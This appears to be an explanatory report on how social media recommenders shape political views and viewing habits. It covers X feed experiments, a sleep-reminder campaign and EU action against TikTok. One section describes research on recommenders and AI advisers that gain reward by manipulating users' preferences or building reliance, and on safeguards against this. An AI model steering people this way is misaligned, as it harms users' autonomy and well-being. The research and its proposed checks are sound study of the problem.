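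A separate field experiment supports the idea that following accounts can change views. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes how researchers gave young American adults incentives to follow five video creators during the 2024 election campaign. Following progressive creators moved people's policy attitudes to the left. A comparison group followed creators who almost never discussed politics, which helped to separate the effect of the content from the effect of using social media more.

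The evidence for persistence on X is less direct. Gauthier and colleagues never switched the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same person. The people whose algorithmic feed they switched off had been using it before the study began, and nobody knows what views they would have held or which accounts they would have followed without it. The share of people following any conservative account also rose by only 3.7 points, about half the change in views of Zelensky, so seeing posts in the feed probably had some effect even on people who followed no new accounts.

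People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from everyone else. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment could not account for unmeasured traits such as a desire for control. Since the algorithmic feed was the default, many had probably used it before. For them, the experiment measured the effect of returning to that feed, which might be larger or smaller than the effect of using it for the first time.

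### Null results on Facebook and YouTube

Gauthier and colleagues recount that academics worked with Meta to test a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The feed changed the political content users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three related experiments on Meta's platforms that also found no effect on such attitudes. One reduced reshares, another showed people less from like-minded sources, and a third removed political advertising.

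Research on YouTube has concentrated on filter bubbles, in which users are shown mostly content that agrees with them, and rabbit holes, in which a chain of recommendations leads to steadily more extreme material. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*) built a site like YouTube, using real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they altered the recommendations to be balanced or slanted. Even heavily slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's policy attitudes. They conclude that the burden of proof is now on those who say that algorithms polarise people, but add that academic experiments like theirs can miss small effects.

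*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) studied recommendations using the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many who watched far-right videos. Four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos of each history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three watched videos that YouTube recommended. For example, one of the three always clicked on the top suggestion in the sidebar.

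On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real user had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The videos did not become more extreme as the accounts followed more recommendations, so there was no evidence of a rabbit hole. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially when the far-right history was long.

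These results concern viewing from late 2021 to 2022, after YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, so they don't rule out rabbit holes in earlier years. It is also hard to treat a real user's history as a record of independent preferences, because people may have found some of their favourite channels through earlier recommendations, just as users of X found activists. The automated accounts show what the recommender does with a given history, but not how the history came about.

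### How far the results fit together

The X result is consistent with Meta's chronological-feed experiment if an algorithm's political effects persist after it is switched off. Meta's academic partners tested only switching the algorithm off, which had no political effect on X either. But they would also have found no effect if Facebook's algorithm had never affected anyone's politics. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for people who had long used Facebook without it, and there may be few such people.

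Gauthier and colleagues point out that persistence would also explain why leaving a platform can have effects that switching off its algorithm does not, since people who leave stop seeing the accounts they follow. In a 2018 experiment, deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a similar 2020 experiment, deactivation lowered reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

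Persistence does not explain the results of Liu and colleagues, because they switched slanted recommendations on. But their interventions were short, whereas participants on X used the algorithm for seven weeks and could follow more accounts during that time. YouTube's sidebar also seems to stop reflecting a user's earlier political viewing within 30 videos, while a followed account on X stays until the user removes it. A lasting effect may therefore depend on whether a platform stores people's past choices in a form that remains after the recommender is switched off.

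Differences in content matter too. X is more political than most platforms, and its owner, Elon Musk, has strong political views, although he endorsed Trump only a year after the experiment. Earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, offers the simpler explanation that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in the United States in 2023 was more conservative content. The same software might push the other way in another country. The experiment can't show whether the owner's preferences or the users' clicks produced the tilt.

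The choice of outcomes also explains part of the disagreement. Party identification and affective polarisation did not change in either the X or the Meta chronological-feed experiment, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes are too settled to change within weeks. Opinions on a current prosecution or war may be easier to influence. But Liu and colleagues also measured attitudes to policy and found little effect, so the X result still needs to be replicated with more people who start on the chronological feed.

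### Re-ranking hostile posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, which makes the effects of ranking hard to separate. It brings back news and removes posts from strangers, but keeps hostile posts from followed accounts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) left X's ranking running and moved only posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or contempt for democracy. A language model checked each political post for eight such attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About a tenth of the posts people saw before the intervention met this standard.

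In summer 2024, 1,256 American partisans took part in two ten-day experiments, which left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, the researchers then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of half the participants. In the other, they added more hostile posts. Both had a control group whose feeds were unaltered. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. The confidence intervals only just exclude zero, but the opposite results from two separate experiments strengthen the case that the posts caused the change.

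People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Changes in time on the site, likes and reposts were not statistically significant. The like rate fell from 4.96 to 4.15 percent when hostile posts were scarcer, so a larger experiment might find a small drop in engagement.

Re-ranking affected polarisation and switching to a chronological feed did not, probably because re-ranking made a larger change to what users saw. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, political posts made up about 50 percent of the algorithmic feed and 47 percent of the chronological one, and a chronological feed does not filter out hostile posts from the accounts in it.

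### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues extended this approach to Facebook, Reddit and X in a six-month experiment with 9,386 people around the 2024 election. They chose two rankings themselves and selected three more through a competition among researchers. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' usual feeds.

| Ranking | What it changes | Effect on the polarisation index, in standard deviations |
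|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that software rates highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that contradict common ideas of what liberals or conservatives think | Not significant |
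| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts posts from 95 credible news sources with varied political leanings | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation. Together the rankings reduced the index by 0.027 standard deviations, or about one percentile point for someone at the median. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 degrees came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

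People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X's own ranking had already maximised the time people spent there, outsiders should not have been able to increase it. Stray and colleagues conclude that a ranking can sometimes be better for society without the company losing anything. But the rankings changed on all three sites at once, so some people may have moved time from one site to another. Diverse Approval, unlike the other four rankings, reduced the time people spent on X.

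Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both put posts from unfamiliar sources into the feed, which may have displaced posts that people valued. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones is more promising, because it reduced polarisation by almost as much with no significant loss in experience.

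The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. They had specified ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. Three significant results out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the polarisation effect is so small that it could easily disappear in a replication.

### How the browser extension works and what it misses

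Researchers can change a feed without the platform's permission by using a browser extension, a small program that a user adds to a web browser. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, participants installed the extension and answered a first survey, and their feeds stayed the same for at least two weeks. After that, whenever a participant opened one of the three sites, the extension requested a batch of posts from the platform and sent the posts' text to the researchers' server. The server scored the posts, then reordered, removed or added some according to the participant's assigned ranking. It returned the new list, which the browser displayed in place of the original. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were.

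The control group's posts also went through the server, which returned them unchanged. Every feed came back after the same half-second delay, so that differences in speed would not affect how much each group used the site. The extension also recorded which posts appeared on screen and checked every minute whether the site was open, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memory of how long they had spent there.

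The method makes independent oversight possible, but it requires volunteers to keep research software on their computers for months. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between rankings, but the people who stayed may differ from ordinary users.

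The extension also works only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30 percent of their social media browsing on a desktop, so participants might still have seen the old ranking on their phones. The measured effect is probably smaller than it would have been if the ranking had changed on every device. An extension can't draw on all of the platform's posts either, so Piccardi and colleagues had to insert hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds.

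Like Facebook's trials of its 2018 change, these experiments were too small to give creators a reason to adapt. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would encourage more constructive posts and have a larger effect. Creators might equally learn which phrases the software wrongly classifies as compassionate.

These experiments also don't capture network effects. If a ranking makes people less hostile, they may post less hostile things, which their friends then see, but most of the friends in these experiments still had the old feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) approaches this problem by estimating how a whole debate would look under a chronological feed. It finds that the opposing sides would be consistently less separated, an effect that surveys of individuals would not detect. The estimate depends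 on assumptions about how people would behave, which a randomized experiment avoids. An experiment that changed the feeds of entire communities could capture both creators' reactions and network effects, but researchers would probably need the platform's cooperation to run it.

### How X's ranking has changed since 2023

X has replaced the ranking software that Gauthier and colleagues tested. The helloai newsletter article *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* describes the code that Twitter published in March 2023 as many services with hundreds of hand-designed features. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the published weights gave a reply as much weight as 75 reposts if the post's author answered it. Twitter rewarded conversation far more than approval, as Facebook did in 2018.

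In January 2026 X published the code of a new feed-ranking system. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that it uses a transformer, a type of neural network, adapted from a language model by Musk's company xAI. According to the documentation of xAI's *x-algorithm*, the system collects posts from followed accounts and from the rest of X, predicts how likely the user is to react to each one in various ways, and ranks them by a weighted combination of these predictions. The system still ranks posts by predicted engagement, but it now relies mostly on one trained model. Readers can learn less from this model's code about which posts it will favour than they could from hand-written features, so experiments are still needed to find out.

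X adjusted its algorithm again in July 2026, giving more prominence to people who follow each other. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) reports that the head of product, Nikita Bier, said the algorithm had lacked information about mutual follows and that replies had come to feel like a battleground among strangers. In October Musk announced that X would rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) adds that new models are meant to better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it, but that the effect on feeds is uncertain.

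The 2023 experiment therefore can't establish whether X still favours conservative posts. The proposed reason its effects persisted is more likely to still apply, because the feed still includes posts from accounts users don't follow, and users can still choose to follow them.

The chronological feed has become harder to use as a comparison. Social Media Today reports that X now also ranks the "Following" tab by predicted engagement, using its Grok AI. Users can still choose chronological order through a menu, according to NDTV. In 2023 researchers only had to ask participants to stay on a tab, but anyone repeating the experiment now would also have to make sure participants had changed this setting.

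## A sleep-reminder campaign that increased late-night viewing

Platforms also experiment on their own feeds, and their recommenders usually keep learning during these experiments. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed an experiment in which a large Chinese short-video platform showed users clips urging them to go to sleep. Targeted users spent more time on the app at night, and part of the effect remained eight weeks after the campaign.

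### The campaign and its results

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends 1.8 hours on the app. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers, as if speaking to a friend, that it was late and time for bed.

The platform's recommender scores each candidate video using the user's past behaviour, the video's features and circumstances such as the time of day. It then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a fixed bonus to the scores of the sleep reminders between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10 percent of users. The bonus made a reminder more likely, but not certain, to appear. Each user's bonus ended after one reminder appeared, so nobody received more than one boosted reminder.

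Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the boosted group's late-night use was 14.75 percent higher and its total use was 2.18 percent higher. The differences shrank after the bonus ended but did not disappear. The table gives weekly estimates, which differ slightly from the daily ones for the campaign week.

| Difference between boosted and control groups | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
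|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +6.9% | +6.1% | +4.9% | +4.8% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.8% | +0.9% | +0.9% | not significant |

The late-night effect is statistically clear in every week. The later effect on total use is much less certain, and half of the estimates for weeks 1 to 6 are significant only at the loose 10 percent level.

These averages cover everyone in the boosted group, although only 18.5 percent of them received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. If the bonus affected people only through the reminders, the whole effect comes from the extra 16 percent who received one. Luo and colleagues calculate that late-night use among these people rose by 93 percent. That is a surprisingly large effect for one clip of under 30 seconds, so its size needs replication. The direction is more certain, because the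 two groups were nearly identical beforehand and people who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no difference.

### How one clip could change a feed for weeks

Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity content. It seldom showed them any, so it collected little evidence that could correct the estimate. The campaign made it show these people a celebrity video, and they responded by watching more. The recommender's next update took those responses into account, and the feed continued to favour related content after the bonus had ended. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration, where exploration means showing people items whose appeal is uncertain to learn from their reactions.

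Their mathematical model explains why ordinary use had not already corrected the error. Changing a recommendation policy costs something, for example in retraining and engineering work, so the platform ignores small revisions to its estimates. The inaction zone is the range of new estimates that are too close to the old one to justify a change. Let m be the platform's estimate of how much celebrity content suits a group of users, and θ the share that would really suit them. New evidence moves the estimate part of the way from m to θ. The platform changes the feed only if

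ω|θ − m| > Δ

where ω is the weight of the new evidence, between 0 and 1, and Δ is the smallest revision worth acting on.

Suppose that 50 percent celebrity content would suit the group best, but the platform's estimate is 10 percent, and the platform changes the feed only when its estimate moves by more than 10 percentage points. Ordinary viewing includes so few celebrity videos that ω is 0.1, so the estimate rises by 4 points and the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises by 20 points and the platform increases the share of celebrity content to 30 percent. Ending the campaign does not reverse this, because the platform has already changed its policy. Before the campaign, the feed resembled a stable point in performative prediction, since the data it produced gave the platform no reason to change it.

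Luo and colleagues could not observe the platform's updates, and the platform did not tell them the size of the bonus. They inferred the mechanism from what the feeds contained before and after.

### Testing the explanation

The mix of videos in the feed changed and stayed changed over the next eight weeks. In relative terms, the share of recommendations devoted to games rose by 3.9 percent and that of anime by 2.5 percent, while books fell by 2.4 percent and cars by 1.8 percent. The categories that gained most tended to be those already common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. These changes are hard to explain by the novelty of the clips, which should have mostly increased viewing of the clips themselves, or by celebrities persuading people to value late-night entertainment, an effect that should have faded as people forgot the message.

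The clips might also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the recommender offered from the proportion of offers that people played. The proportion played rose in almost every category. How closely a category was connected with celebrities was significantly related to the change in what the recommender offered, but not to the rise in the proportion played. They conclude that advertising alone probably cannot explain the result. People also did not watch more live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, so there is little sign that they had simply grown fonder of the app.

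Some of the evidence fits the explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment barely gained after the campaign, rising from 2.03 to about 2.04 percent of recommendations, a much smaller relative increase than games had. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the campaign would change feeds most for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but none is statistically significant. The analysis of categories also counts each user's days as separate observations, which probably makes small changes look more certain than they are.

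Habit is another possible explanation. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would have made people repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas the feeds changed. But a person who stays up late for a week may keep doing so, and the recommender takes the time of day into account. If late-night feeds contain more games and anime, the new mix could partly result from the extra viewing rather than cause it. This would also fit with late-night use staying higher for longer than total use.

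Finally, the two groups shared a recommender, so what the boosted group watched may have changed the control group's feeds. Luo and colleagues expect this change to be small, because only a tenth of users had the bonus and each person's feed depends largely on their own history. It would also make the groups more alike, so the true effect of the bonus would be larger than the estimate.

### Better recommendations or a failed campaign?

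If Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the campaign improved the recommender by correcting its mistaken estimate of people's tastes. They suggest that platforms could run such campaigns deliberately to discover interests their recommenders have missed.

Users sometimes try to do the same. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models a platform that explores too little to learn a minority's tastes, so it shows them whatever the majority likes. If enough majority users deliberately interact with a niche item, the recommender starts offering it to the people who want it. A platform that earns money from engagement also benefits, even when the users mean it as a protest.

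The sleep campaign, however, was meant to get people to bed, and by that standard it failed. A better-suited feed doesn't help someone who wants to stop watching at 2 a.m. The reminders may have worked slightly for people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign. Among them, late-night use was about 2 percent lower in the boosted group, but the difference is only marginally significant.

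Usage data cannot show which reading is right, because people would watch more under either one. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or well-being and leave the effect on users' welfare open. The platform earns money from advertising, virtual gifts and sales, so it has little financial reason to check whether something that increases use also harms users.

### Can a recommender gain by changing its users?

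In Luo and colleagues' account, people's tastes stay the same and the recommender learns them. A recommender could also change those tastes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by steering its users so that they become easier to predict.

Researchers first studied such loops in simulations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users with fixed tastes who chose items partly by their own judgement and partly by how highly the recommender ranked them. Repeatedly retraining the recommender on these choices made the users behave more alike without making them better off. Users whose behaviour became most like other users' tended to benefit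 least from their choices.

The simulation in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) lets users' tastes change as well. Clicking on an item usually strengthened a user's interest in it and not clicking weakened it, so interests drifted towards extremes. The drift was fastest when the recommender had perfect information about the user and always showed the items most likely to deepen her interest. Random recommendations slowed the drift but did not stop it. Jiang and colleagues found that a steady supply of new items could prevent it, because the recommender could then limit how often it showed any one item. These results assume that exposure strengthens interest, but people also get bored.

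Neither simulation included a recommender that changes users because doing so increases its reward. Rewarding a recommender only for the next click is meant to remove any gain from influencing later clicks, but Krueger and colleagues showed that this safeguard can fail. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chose between two actions, one of which lowered its immediate reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. They trained the program to consider only the present reward, and simple versions learned to avoid that action. They then trained many copies side by side, regularly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Programs that had taken the action in the previous round scored higher when they were compared, so the selection often favoured them.

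The same method made a simulated news recommender more accurate, but it also made its users' interests change faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program between separate groups of users, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A company does something similar when it compares several versions of a ranking and keeps the one with the highest engagement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that repeated retraining and tuning could favour manipulative strategies this way, even if each model predicts only short-term behaviour.

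Platforms have also begun to train recommenders for long-term engagement using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) formally explains why such a system could have an incentive to manipulate opinions. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed checking for this before release. Their method trains a model on past interactions to predict how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender. It then compares the prediction with a "safe" baseline, such as how preferences would develop if recommendations were random. In a simulation, the recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35 percent worse on this measure than one that considered only the next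 choice. Penalizing departures from the baseline reduced the shifts, and the recommender still generated engagement.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. People's tastes change for good reasons, such as discovering a new kind of music, and a penalty based on random recommendations would discourage some of these changes too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Some can permit undesirable influence, and the rest are too cautious to be practical.

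The length of the interaction also matters. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that earns approval in each round and can spend effort making a person more reliant on it. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance if sessions last 16 rounds, but not if they last 15. A test with short sessions would miss this behaviour. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, but cannot undo influence the adviser has already had.

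### What researchers have observed on real platforms

The evidence from real platforms is much thinner. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. The sleep experiment does not fill this gap, because its result has two possible explanations. People in the boosted group played a larger share of the videos they received, which could mean that the recommender matched their existing tastes better or that their tastes had moved towards what it offered. Researchers who used automated accounts on YouTube found no drift to extremes, but such accounts have no tastes that could change.

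There is better evidence that recommenders change what people consume and what creators make. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that recommenders can lead each person to explore more while concentrating overall demand on fewer items. This partly supports Chaney and colleagues, since people can become more alike even as each tries more things.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ran a live experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users. They reserved some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos, and stopped showing a video in those places once it had received enough positive responses. Over three months, about 50 percent more videos went on to reach each of several popularity thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million further positive responses, than without the reserved places. This difference grew over time because creators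 whose videos had received the extra exposure made more videos that found an audience.

### How to evaluate an intervention that the recommender learns from

A week-long test would have shown that the sleep campaign was increasing late-night use, but not that the increase would outlast the campaign. A team that counted only how many people watched the reminders might have called the campaign a success. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend following users for longer and measuring effects on the whole system. For this campaign, that meant tracking total use and every category in the feed, including those unrelated to sleep or celebrities.

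Longer tests do not solve the problem of shared data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes how a comparison between two versions of a recommender is distorted when each learns from the other's users. Suppose a new version shows more untested videos, which reduces each user's enjoyable viewing by 2 minutes a day. If everyone has the new version, what it learns adds 3 minutes for each user, so launching it would add 1 minute overall. In an ordinary A/B test with equal groups, only half the users generate this extra data, but both versions learn from it, so both groups gain 1.5 minutes. Because the gain is the same in both groups, the test shows only the 2-minute loss, and the company rejects a version that would have increased enjoyable viewing.

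There are several remedies, each with a cost:

| Design | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Each version learns only from its own users | Each version has less data than it would have after launch |
| Separate users and videos | Each group also has its own set of videos | Everyone has fewer videos to choose from |
| Groups of similar users | Whole groups or countries receive the same version | Some information still passes between groups |

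In the example, separate training data would reduce the measured loss to half a minute, but that figure would still be wrong because the new version would learn from only half the users. Su and colleagues divided both users and videos. If 5 percent of users explore 5 percent of the videos, each video gets about as much exploration as it would if the whole platform used the new version.

Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the problem in a live test that assigned versions by country. The new version promoted recent videos. Among countries that kept the old version, people engaged more with recent videos where viewing had overlapped more with that of countries using the new one. The researchers caution that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

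A platform can also control how much a recommender learns from particular data. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) proposes weighting the training data so that a version of the recommender learns less from recommendations it probably would not have made. Brennan and colleagues object that the probabilities needed for this weighting may be hard to estimate in practice.

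For a welfare campaign, a platform could leave the responses out of training. Excluding reactions to the reminders would be easy, but much of the useful information may be in what people watched next. If the platform also excluded the rest of the night, it would lose data about what those people like, including some that could improve their daytime feeds. It could start by excluding the data for a random half of the people in the campaign. If late-night use then returned to normal only in that half, the lasting effect would likely come from the recommender's learning. If it stayed high in both halves, habit would be the more likely cause, and changing the training data would do little to help people sleep.

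## TikTok's For You feed under the EU Digital Services Act

Since 2023, the Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms in the European Union to look for harmful effects of their own feeds and reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this duty. One of its main cases concerns TikTok's "For You" feed, an endless series of short videos that a recommender picks for each user. In November 2026 the Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of the feed drawing people into long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

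### What the Act requires

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission put TikTok in this category on 25 April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026).

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, which are risks to society from a very large platform's design or use. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, summarises the four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to health, minors and well-being, including gender-based violence. Companies must consider how their recommenders contribute to each. They must repeat the assessment every year and before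 launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Under such a rule, Facebook would probably have had to assess its 2018 ranking change in advance.

Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find, using measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. They must consider how these measures affect fundamental rights, since deleting too much content is also a risk. The Act lists options, such as changing the interface or testing and adapting the recommender, but companies choose among them.

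Article 37 requires each company to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 42 requires the company to publish the risk assessment, the audit report and an account of what it did in response to the audit.

Article 38 requires each recommender to have at least one version that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a user's personal data. Users have to select this version themselves, and most participants in the X experiment had been using the default feed.

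Under Article 40, regulators can make a company explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms, as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. Researchers who study systemic risks can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. For other data, they need approval from a national regulator, which vets them first.

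A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. IT-Online reports that the amount depends on how serious the breach is, how long it lasted and whether the company has broken the rules before.

### The Commission's findings against TikTok in 2026

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. Before it decides such a case, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings, which work like a charge sheet, and lets it inspect the evidence and reply in writing. TikTok received three sets of preliminary findings in 2026.

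The February findings concerned addictive design, meaning infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use in its assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also considered TikTok's safeguards weak because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. The sleep reminders kept people watching, so there is good reason to measure the effects of such breaks before relying on them.

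The July findings concerned minors' accounts. Minors can make their accounts public, which may let people without a TikTok account watch their videos. The European Commission also objects that the For You feed can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user (*Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wants minors' videos to be visible by default only to people they have accepted.

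On 6 November, the European Commission addressed the recommender itself in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026). The "rabbit hole effect" it describes mainly concerns repetition, whereas researchers looking for rabbit holes on YouTube tested whether recommendations grew more extreme. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials said that one such video may be harmless, but hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health.

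The alleged mechanism is a feedback loop. If someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the recommender treats this as a sign of interest and offers more of them. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's press release, which alleges that TikTok did not adequately examine how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes and that its measures to diversify the feed do not reduce repetition enough. The Commission adds that the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

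The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

Officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data, and that mental health specialists and system designers had helped them study some 20,000 videos. The officials keep their test methods secret so that platforms cannot tune their feeds to pass. This secrecy is a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law, but it means independent researchers cannot yet check the result.

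TikTok rejects most of the Commission's findings. It called the February findings "categorically false", as DW reported, and promised to challenge them by every available means. In July it responded more mildly, saying it would review the findings and "continue to engage constructively with the Commission" (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*). In November a spokesperson said that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works, and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

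In a round-up on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described the rabbit-hole finding as preliminary. TikTok may yet persuade the Commission to drop or narrow it.

### What TikTok's own assessment covers

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. In it, TikTok accepts that watching similar videos repeatedly may harm people even if every video follows its rules. The company calls this "Concentrated Content". Its main safeguard is dispersion, in which software avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes.

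In its assessment, TikTok rates the risk of rabbit holes only as part of a group that includes excessive use and dangerous challenges. It rates the group "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them, so a reader cannot tell how serious TikTok considers rabbit holes in particular, or whether it considers them worse for teenagers than for adults.

As evidence of the improvement, TikTok cites the videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals cannot show whether dispersion works. Isola adds that TikTok does not state how much repetition it tolerates, and that it judges its user controls by how many people use them rather than by their effect on the feed.

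TikTok may have better evidence than it has published. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal review, according to which TikTok had kept a control group of about 10 percent of its users from receiving design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case alone cannot show whether the changes would have protected him, but comparing the control group with everyone else could show how much the changes reduced repetition, which the published assessment leaves out. A control group is much harder to justify for a safety measure than for a new button, especially once the company has reason to think the measure works.

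### Do skipping and "not interested" change the feed?

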